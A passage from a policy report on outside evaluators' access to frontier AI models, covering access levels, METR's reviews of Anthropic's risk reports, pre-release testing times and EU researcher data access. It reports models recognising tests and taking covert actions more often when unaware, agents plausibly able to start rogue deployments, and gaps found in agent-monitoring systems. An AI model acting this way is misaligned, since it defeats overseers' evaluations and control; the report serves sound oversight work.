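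The election test also cannot show how many voters got bad advice. Dewey Digital took its questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, a sensible substitute for the questions people ask chatbots, which only the companies can see. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 250,000 Claude conversations from a single week, about 0.51% were about elections or voting, 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for, and 0.002% broke Anthropic's election rules. That last figure is at most five conversations. A handful of sorting mistakes could have doubled it or reduced it to zero, and an outsider would need the conversations to check for such mistakes.

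Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with enough computing power can then remove the safeguards, train the model further and study its internals, so outsiders can check many claims about its abilities without asking the developer. But outsiders can't learn from the weights how people use the model or how the company decided to release it. Users can also donate their chat histories to researchers. These are real conversations, but people in a crisis are probably less likely than most to donate theirs.

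### Degrees of access to a model

For closed models, whose weights are secret, the developer decides what outsiders see beyond the public product. Researchers usually describe this access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, an evaluator can also inspect the model's internal workings and usually change them. Grey-box access falls in between. An evaluator might see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, or train the model further on chosen examples.

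Those probabilities help measure rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous reply once in 10,000 attempts. A black-box tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. A grey-box tester can estimate how likely the reply is by multiplying the probabilities of its words. Further training can reveal hidden abilities. If a little of it makes a model good at a task it used to refuse or fail, the model probably had the ability already.

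White-box methods can also help explain why a model did something. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, argued this in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which introduced a joint paper of the same name. White-box access matters for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently, because a black-box tester would have to stumble on the trigger.

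Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked which access different kinds of research need. They reviewed published papers, interviewed AI researchers, and sorted access into five categories:

- sampling, which means sending prompts and collecting replies, ideally with their probabilities;
- fine-tuning, or training the model further;
- inspecting its internals;
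- modifying its internals;
- information about the model, such as its training data and earlier versions.

Most evaluations at the time required only sampling a model's outputs, preferably after some fine-tuning. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a model produces its behaviour, often also needed to inspect and modify its internals. Some researchers had dropped projects because they could not get suitable access to the most capable models. Others could show that a model had an ability but could not explain why, because they knew too little about its training.

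Bucknall and Trager proposed that developers build a research API that would let trusted researchers see output probabilities, fine-tune models and compare related models that differ in one respect, such as size. Researchers would also know which model they were using, and old versions would stay available so that others could repeat an experiment after the company had replaced the model. Both features would have helped Steel and colleagues. To limit the security risk, each researcher would get only the access that the project required. But someone has to judge in advance what a project requires, and researchers often change direction once they find something.

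*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out a newer scheme with three levels of access that a company can give an evaluator. The levels cover information and time as well as the model itself.

At Access Level 1 (AL1), the evaluator has black-box access before release, for at least 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues use "black-box" broadly, since the evaluator also gets reasoning traces and versions of the model without safeguards. The company describes its safeguards and internal tests but doesn't have to show the test results. OpenAI, for example, once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own. An evaluator at this level can find obvious dangers and offer basic assurance, but failing to find dangers doesn't prove there are none.

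AL2 adds grey-box access and a detailed description of how the company ran its tests. The evaluator can fine-tune the model, see how the safety filters respond and design attacks around the filters' weak points. The evaluator can then judge more confidently how dangerous the model could become in the hands of a determined attacker. AL3 adds white-box access, full internal test reports with transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data. With these, the evaluator can check the company's published results against its internal records and make the best available estimate of the upper limits of what the model can do.

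Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for frontier developers. They describe AL3 as experimental, because outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models and most of the evidence that the methods work came from open ones. They match the levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but acknowledge that others could read the code differently. Some evaluations have not met even AL1. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had about a week.

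More access of one kind does not always make up for a lack of another. An evaluator with the entire training dataset but only black-box access could still miss a backdoor. An evaluator given extra documents but only a week to work may not have time to read them.

### Models that recognise tests

Bucknall and Trager warned in 2023 that sampling might not be enough to evaluate future models. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a collaboration with Brundage's organisation AVERI, argues that sampling is now not enough to evaluate the risk of loss of control, meaning AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. Models often recognise tests and may behave better in them, so a deceptive model could, on this argument, look harmless until its release. Black-box results would then be weak evidence of safety, and they would get weaker as models became better at spotting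 tests.

In an experiment with OpenAI's model o3, Apollo had found that the model took covert actions more often when its reasoning did not mention a test. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A critic complained that Anthropic gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5.2. Nobody can run the experiment through an ordinary API, because it requires editing the model's reasoning partway through.

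Reading the reasoning is not enough either, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview said it suspected a test in 0.8% of cases, while tools that read its activations detected an unstated suspicion in 6.5%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to test awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

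Apollo Research concludes that evaluators need, at a minimum:

- raw reasoning traces;
- the ability to fine-tune the model;
- versions with fewer safeguards;
- the model's activations.

If a company suppresses a model's awareness that it is being tested when running its own evaluations, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. More generally, they should get whatever access the company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it or that something else works as well.

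The case for going beyond black-box access is strong, but it is less clear that evaluators always need access to a model's internals. The o3 experiment required control over the model's reasoning, which falls well short of full white-box access. The activation results are suggestive, but a tool for reading activations can be wrong and needs checking against cases where the answer is known. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed about whether such methods would become reliable enough for evaluations. Apollo also has a stake in the outcome, because deeper access would make its work easier.

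Usage records can help researchers avoid part of the problem, because a model that behaves well only in tests might misbehave in conversations with real customers. But the misbehaviour may be very rare, and anyone searching for it needs a reliable way to recognise it among millions of conversations.

### What a usage figure hides

Rare events are hard to count even when a company is trying to be open. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in a given week, 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

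Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier flags 0.15% of users for suicidal planning or intent, and that it catches 80% of the true cases. The flagged users include the true cases it catches and the other users it flags by mistake:

flagged share = (true rate × 80%) + ((1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate)

If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the other users, the true rate is about 0.06%. If it wrongly flags 0.01%, the true rate is about 0.175%, nearly three times as high. For every million users, the two possibilities look like this:

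| Per million users | False-alarm rate of 0.1% | False-alarm rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Flagged by mistake | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| Flagged correctly | about 500 | about 1,400 |
| True cases missed | about 125 | about 350 |
| All true cases | about 625 | about 1,750 |

Either classifier would look excellent in a system card, since even the worse one correctly classifies 99.9% of the people who are not in danger. But because true cases are rare, two-thirds of the people the worse one flags are false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease. It calls its 0.15% figure an estimate and may already have corrected it for classification errors, but the announcement gives no error rates, so readers cannot make the correction themselves.

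An outsider could tell the two cases apart by having clinicians read a random sample of flagged conversations and record which ones showed real signs of suicidal planning or intent. Out of 100 flagged users, the clinicians would confirm about 33 in the first case and about 93 in the second, so a small sample would be enough.

Checking that the classifier catches 80% of true cases is much harder, because the cases it misses are among the users it did not flag. In the first case, about one unflagged user in 8,000 is a missed case, so clinicians who read the chats of 10,000 random users would expect to find only one or two. The 80% figure matters just as much, because the estimated true rate would double if the classifier caught only 40%. Researchers could save effort by concentrating on conversations that the classifier almost flagged, but they would still miss people whose distress it didn't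 detect at all. The chats are also extremely private and would need strong protection.

The labels would have some error too. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether the model's responses were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Recognising suicidal intent is a different task, but experts would probably disagree about which conversations show it in some cases as well.

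The same uncertainty affects claims of improvement. OpenAI estimated that its changes had reduced undesired responses about self-harm and suicide by 65% in real use. Outsiders could test the old and new models on difficult conversations, if both were still available, to see whether the new one did better. But they could not confirm the 65% figure, because it depends on which real conversations OpenAI's system detected. If the system missed people who only hinted at their distress, the figure would leave out the users the model was perhaps most likely to fail.

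### Checking the company as well as the model

A researcher with complete access to a model and its chats with customers could still miss much of the risk. Such access would not have revealed the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms, because the gap was in a different part of the company's operations. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor examines one part and treats it as representative of the whole. An auditor might study the public product but not a riskier internal version, or approve filters that the company loosens a month later. Good security around an API also offers little protection if thieves can copy the weights from a poorly protected server.

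The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, while Charnock and colleagues' levels (ALs) grade what the evaluator receives. A month of white-box work on one model would give an evaluator much of AL3 but little evidence about the company.

| Level | What the auditors get | A conclusion they could draw | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks; black-box access to several versions; written statements from the company | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
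| AAL-2 | Months; grey-box access; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across the company | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas they did not sample; undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3 | Several years; white-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
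| AAL-4 | Continuous checks by several independent teams; unannounced inspections; logs that reveal tampering | The company kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised hardware |

The biggest practical step is probably from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value, so their conclusions offer little to a reader who distrusts the company. At AAL-2, they draw conclusions from evidence they gathered themselves and can catch carelessness or selective reporting of favourable test results, but they still assume that the company is not deceiving them. At AAL-4, they no longer make that assumption. Brundage and colleagues intended this level for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

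They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They stress that these estimates are very uncertain. Even the highest would be small next to Anthropic's planned investment of at least $1 billion in the Accenture programme. For a frontier developer, the sensitivity of the information and the demands on staff are likely to be bigger obstacles than the fee.

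Of the evidence listed in the table at the start, the evidence needed to test claims about conduct is the least technical but in some ways the most intrusive. A written policy shows only what a company meant to do, so auditors would need to read incident reports, meeting notes and the records of particular release decisions to learn what it did. They would then ask staff in different departments how those decisions came about, because an engineer might mention an exception that nobody wrote down.

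A company could still leave things out. To detect this, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors pick logs at random, compare the company's public and private documents, and give employees a protected way to report problems. Auditors could also check how the company used its computing power, since an undisclosed large training run would leave some of it unexplained. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors already do. A section left blank, as some were under the voluntary codes, would count against the company.

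## What have evaluators found when developers let them in?

Most of the published evidence on how access affects evaluators' judgments comes from METR, which reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025 and four more times in 2026. METR generally agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but the private material sometimes raised and sometimes lowered its opinion of Anthropic's arguments.

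### Checking Anthropic's arguments

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for duties that the company's safety policy might later impose.

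For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a critique by another of its teams, and samples of data from its alignment tests. METR also interviewed key employees and sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. It asked, among other things, whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. Anthropic answered, but METR could not publish the answers.

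METR agreed that the risk was low. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the claim was vague about which tasks counted as complex, and that the model might act on a misaligned goal without writing the goal down. METR considered this unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models.

An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three and nine. The drop doesn't equal the number of corrections, because some of the remaining issues were new and Anthropic had dealt with others by explaining itself privately, but METR wrote that the published report addressed many of its objections. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic also told readers that it had given METR an estimate of how much more computing power went into Opus 4 than into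 an earlier model. The estimate stayed secret, which METR thought was appropriate.

In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR read five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it had two major disagreements with Anthropic. It thought the alignment tests were weaker evidence than Anthropic suggested, because Opus 4.6 might have recognised them as tests and because they had missed some minor misbehaviour. It also found very little evidence on the upper limits of what the model could do without human help.

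The private answers affected several of METR's judgements. Anthropic had scanned its training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, for any that rewarded power-seeking. After Anthropic explained the results and how staff had checked them, METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor. METR also learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments, though Anthropic had done a basic human check of those.

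On another point, the private information weakened Anthropic's case. The company argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because it was so similar to its predecessor, Opus 4.5. METR learned privately how much the scale and training had changed, made its own rough measurements of the model's abilities, and concluded that the similarity could not offer strong reassurance.

One of Anthropic's experiments measured how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic also privately admitted to METR that this experiment had problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower than the reported figure. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the report's other experiments. People who read only the public report had no reason to make either adjustment.

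### The survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so its main evidence on the limits of Opus 4.6 was a survey of 16 of its own employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could. METR criticised the survey in March and returned to it in May in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

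METR saw the survey questions, which the public had not seen. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 45%, the results would have been the same as if they had all thought it was zero. METR considered this a significant problem because Anthropic was using the answers to support a claim of very low risk. It considered the small number of respondents a minor problem.

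The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's title named the safety level Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the introduction told staff that their answers would be a main input to that decision. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR's randomised trials on how AI affects programmers' productivity had also left it sceptical that people can judge such effects accurately.

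Five of the 16 had at first chosen a higher probability. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or taken a more pessimistic view of the model on reflection. METR objected that employees might feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation, especially as Anthropic had followed up only with those whose answers implied higher risk. METR saw summaries of these conversations, not the messages, and found no reason to think the pressure had been strong.

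But METR learned from the correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic said it had counted this person as a no because the respondent "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. This error alone barely changes the level of risk, but it shows what access can reveal, because readers could not have found it in the public text.

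METR also disputed Anthropic's reasoning from the survey. Even if AI could not fully automate research, it might write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the overall direction. METR thought this could still speed up AI development enough to create the dangers Anthropic was worried about.

The review took about two months. METR received the supplementary evidence on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, and sent a draft on April 14. On May 8, it published two versions of its review. One assessed the report as METR had received it, and the other left out objections that METR expected Anthropic to resolve, including the one about the missing answer. Publishing both was sensible because readers could see the mistake and the expected correction.

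METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly for reasons not in Anthropic's report. METR had run its own tests on Opus 4.6, and the model had been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. With only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. In March, METR had also drawn some of its confidence from weeks of public use without a major incident.

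Private material let METR find faults in Anthropic's case, but public evidence did much to support the conclusion, which complicates the argument for access. However, a record of safe public use exists only after a release, so it can't help a company decide whether to release a model, and it doesn't exist for models that stay inside the company.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR got much deeper access later in 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held around 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly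 Redacted* that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests.

The aim was to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Most of the team concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear goals. This judgement drew on private evidence and on a public calculation, which used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines the results of many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny gives METR's estimates:

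| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval makes the main estimate look firmer than it is. Brinsa explains that it reflects only uncertainty about each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty could lower the estimate to 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have made the later progress look faster by comparison.

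Data on unreleased models helped with one of these uncertainties, which was whether progress had sped up lastingly or jumped only once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could have concluded that progress jumped when Mythos appeared and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of newer internal models made a lasting acceleration more plausible, and METR could date each of those models from the day most Anthropic employees received it. But METR did not ask to run the unreleased models itself, so this part of the analysis depended on Anthropic's scores.

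The share of the acceleration that came from AI is harder to determine. Bot Mutiny reports that METR guessed about 80%, with substantial uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. Brinsa reports that in informal polls on the company's Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People can finish individual tasks far more quickly while the company's models improve only twice as fast, because researchers still have to wait for training runs and many experiments lead nowhere.

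Access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. Brinsa recounts that in the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But the company then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate the acceleration on one of the company's main measures and got 1.97. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe the result as roughly two than as below two.

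The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so calling it false would be unfair, but it left out the company's doubt, which mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November alongside the assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 had been low. But it said those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

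The public cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted so much. The company told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Details of bottlenecks would especially help anyone trying to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

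Redaction was a much smaller problem in the earlier reviews. METR wrote in March that the five redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions, and in May Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's review. This is probably partly because those reviews mostly assessed arguments that Anthropic had written for publication, while the autumn assessment started from internal data. If so, deeper access may often lead to better-informed conclusions that readers are less able to check.

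### The pilot with four companies

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to stop them. METR expected their robustness to increase substantially within months.

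The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could ask METR to remove or anonymise the rest. METR mentioned these redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged leaving out some interesting supporting details without telling readers.

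Each company could also leave the pilot without public notice until it had approved its information for the report. If a company had disliked the findings in its private draft and withdrawn, the public would have received a report on the other three and might never have learned that a fourth had taken part. All four named companies stayed, so this is a weakness in the design rather than evidence that anyone hid a bad result. But if future pilots keep this rule, the published results could gradually come to over-represent companies that did well.

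METR was unusually frank about why it had accepted these terms. It depends on good relationships with companies, and it wrote that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A careful researcher might leave out such claims anyway, but regulators and customers would want the comparisons between companies.

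In other engagements, evaluators attacked a company's safeguards directly. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported similar results at OpenAI, where one of its staff had worked with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

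These exercises are probably the clearest case of access leading to a practical improvement. An attack that gets past a monitor proves that the monitor has a gap, and the evaluator doesn't have to trust the company's own figures. The companies also have a strong interest in fixing the gap. They might not respond as readily to a finding that would stop a product launch.

### A few days before a launch

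METR's reviews of the Opus models all appeared after the models were public. Opus 4.6 came out on February 5, 2026, five weeks before METR's March review and three months before the one in May. Testing before a release can influence whether the developer goes ahead with it, but evaluators usually get much less time for it. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the published figures on testing time, using Claude for the research and spot-checking its work. The table shows a selection of these figures, with a last row from METR (2026).

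| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

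The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says at least 20 business days of evaluation is appropriate for most systemic risks, as the AI Act defines them. GPT-5 came closest to that, since METR received a first version four weeks before release. These figures may not be typical, because companies often don't publish how long evaluators had. miclchen notes that the version an evaluator tests can differ meaningfully from the released version.

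Lack of time can leave an evaluator with nothing to report. Apollo Research received a first version of Opus 4.6 on January 24 and a second two days later. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. The model came out ten days after Apollo received the second version. Apollo's refusal was informative, and more honest than a hurried verdict would have been. But a reader who knew only that Anthropic had given outside evaluators access might have assumed that they had all reached a conclusion.

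Evaluators facing a short deadline can rely on the company's results. For Mythos 5.1, METR based its preliminary assessment of the model's research abilities mainly on background trends and on what Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran few tests of its own. This let it cover far more than it could have tested in ten days, but any mistakes in Anthropic's scores could have carried over into METR's assessment. The flawed experiment on hidden side tasks shows that such mistakes happen.

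So the deepest checks have tended to come too late to affect a release, and those done in time have been fairly shallow. The "employee-like access" that Anthropic began giving METR in October 2026 might help, because a team already working inside the company could study a model during development instead of starting from nothing a week before launch. But that depends on Anthropic showing the team new models early.

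### Access on the company's terms

Evaluators' terms of access have improved over time. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said its future as an auditor would depend partly on companies' willingness to give it the necessary access. By 2026, four of the largest developers had let METR test their internal models.

METR's freedom to publish has grown less steadily. In May 2026 Anthropic could still veto the whole review, though METR wrote that it wanted to limit companies to redacting sensitive information. The pilot report, also published in May, needed no company's approval. In October Anthropic again had a veto, this time over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), because METR had agreed to that work before Anthropic announced its new arrangements. The reviewers had only the internal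 version of the Risk Report to work from. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions while the company was reviewing their work.

METR set out its current approach to risk assessments in a policy dated October 14, 2026. Under this policy, Anthropic could redact non-public information from the November publications, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. This improves on the pilot, in which METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant, because readers who know that evidence is missing can at least put less weight on the conclusion.

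Anthropic still controlled what METR could examine. The autumn assessment was supposed to include a check of how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making its models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason. But claims about how much a company spends on safety are among the hardest for outsiders to test, and METR could only report that the check had not happened.

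Donations protect evaluators from only some kinds of pressure. METR could survive without Anthropic's money, but it depends on companies for access and free use of their models, so it could not do this work if Anthropic shut it out. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

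Despite this dependence, METR has criticized Anthropic publicly while hoping for more access. It reported that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, that the company had miscounted a survey answer, and that its public statement about the speed of research was less informative than it could have been. A purely captive evaluator would be unlikely to have published these criticisms. But outsiders cannot see which criticisms METR softened or left out, except for those it has chosen to disclose.

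The companies in these studies are also unlikely to be typical. All of METR's reviews described here concern Anthropic, which asked for them and had reason to expect a tolerable result. A developer with weak safeguards or careless records has more reason to keep evaluators out, and under a voluntary system it can do so without explaining why.

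## How does the Digital Services Act give researchers access to data?

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines in the EU to give data to outsiders who meet certain conditions. The duty applies to designated services, which have at least 45 million monthly EU users and have been placed under the law's strictest rules by the European Commission. Their providers therefore have less choice about outside access than a frontier AI developer, which can stop inviting an evaluator whose findings it dislikes.

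The DSA gives researchers a right to obtain non-public data. It entered into force in November 2022, but researchers had to wait almost three years to use this right because the Commission first had to write the procedure in a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that fills in details. The Commission adopted the act on July 2, 2025, and researchers could apply from October 29, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025).

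### Three routes to the data

Article 40, in the Council of the European Union's text of the law, sets different rules for regulators, vetted researchers and users of public data. Under paragraphs 1 to 3, the Commission can demand any data it needs to check whether a service is obeying the DSA. So can the Digital Services Coordinator (the national regulator that applies the DSA) in the country where the service has its EU base. Both regulators can also make the company explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. They may use what they receive only to monitor compliance, so this power doesn't directly help researchers.

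Paragraph 12 covers data that is publicly accessible on the service, such as the number of comments on a politician's posts. Researchers apply directly to the company and don't need a university post. The company has to provide the data without undue delay, and in real time where that is technically possible. But the company judges the applications, including those from its critics. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025) reports that Snap's application form has 8 questions and Meta's has 55.

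Paragraph 4 is the route to non-public data. Here a coordinator decides which researchers qualify and then demands the data on their behalf.

| Route | Who asks the company | Data | Permitted purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators' access, 40(1) to (3) | The Commission or the coordinator | Whatever they need to check compliance | Monitoring compliance with the DSA |
| Vetted researchers, 40(4) | The coordinator, for the researchers | Data the service holds, including non-public data | Studying DSA systemic risks in the EU; assessing the measures against them |
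| Public data, 40(12) | The researchers | Data publicly accessible on the service | Studying DSA systemic risks in the EU |

The European Commission's delegated act, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), gives examples of data that vetted researchers might request, including records of what individual users saw, networks of relationships between users, results of experiments with new features, and logs of changes to content moderation systems. Some of this data would have helped the academics on Meta's 2020 election project. A similar study could qualify under the DSA if it examined a European election, but not an American one.

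It is less clear how far the right covers a company's internal documents. Seiling and colleagues include documents about governance decisions among the data researchers might seek. But van de Kerkhof's *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* (2025) describes it as uncertain whether the right covers internal policy documents, or information that a platform has inferred about its users. Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, advises in *Article 40 DSA* (2025) that researchers may request any type of data if they meet the legal conditions.

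### Who qualifies, and for what

A researcher becomes "vetted" for one project at a time. Under Article 40(8), applicants have to:

- be affiliated to a research organisation;
- be independent from commercial interests;
- disclose the funding of the research;
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential and to protect personal data, and describe how they will do so;
- show that access to the data, for the time requested, is necessary for the research and proportionate to it;
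- carry out the research for the purposes that the DSA permits;
- commit to publishing the results free of charge, within a reasonable period after finishing the research.

The affiliation rule excludes most freelance journalists and companies' research departments, but Coimisiún na Meán accepts that a civil society organisation may qualify if it conducts scientific research mainly to support its public-interest mission. The organisation can also be outside the EU, which Seiling and colleagues welcome because earlier arrangements favoured American academics with close ties to American companies. Van de Kerkhof worries that where universities are under political pressure, governments might use the data for their own ends, and finds few safeguards against this in the delegated act.

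Coimisiún na Meán warns applicants that they must show they are independent of commercial interests, and that disclosing such an interest is not enough. A paid auditor would probably fail if it applied for data about its own client. Past funding from a platform is harder to judge, and the regulator's guidance gives no general answer. The proof can be fairly simple, because the delegated act asks each applicant for a declaration of independence relevant to the project. The funding rules are more specific, and the coordinator should learn who is paying, how much, in what form and for how long.

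Vetted researchers may use the data for two purposes. They can study systemic risks in the EU, or they can assess how adequate, efficient and effective a service's measures against those risks are. The DSA does not define systemic risk, a term that has a different legal meaning in the EU AI Act. Instead, it lists the main examples:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and non-discrimination;
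- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- harm to public health, to minors or to people's physical and mental well-being, and gender-based violence.

These categories overlap. *The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2025) points out that research on hate speech could come under any of them. That breadth helps applicants but leaves a lot to the coordinator's judgement. Van de Kerkhof notes that access depends on how the coordinator where the platform is based interprets systemic risk. For most of the largest platforms, that coordinator is Coimisiún na Meán.

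### From the data catalogue to a reasoned request

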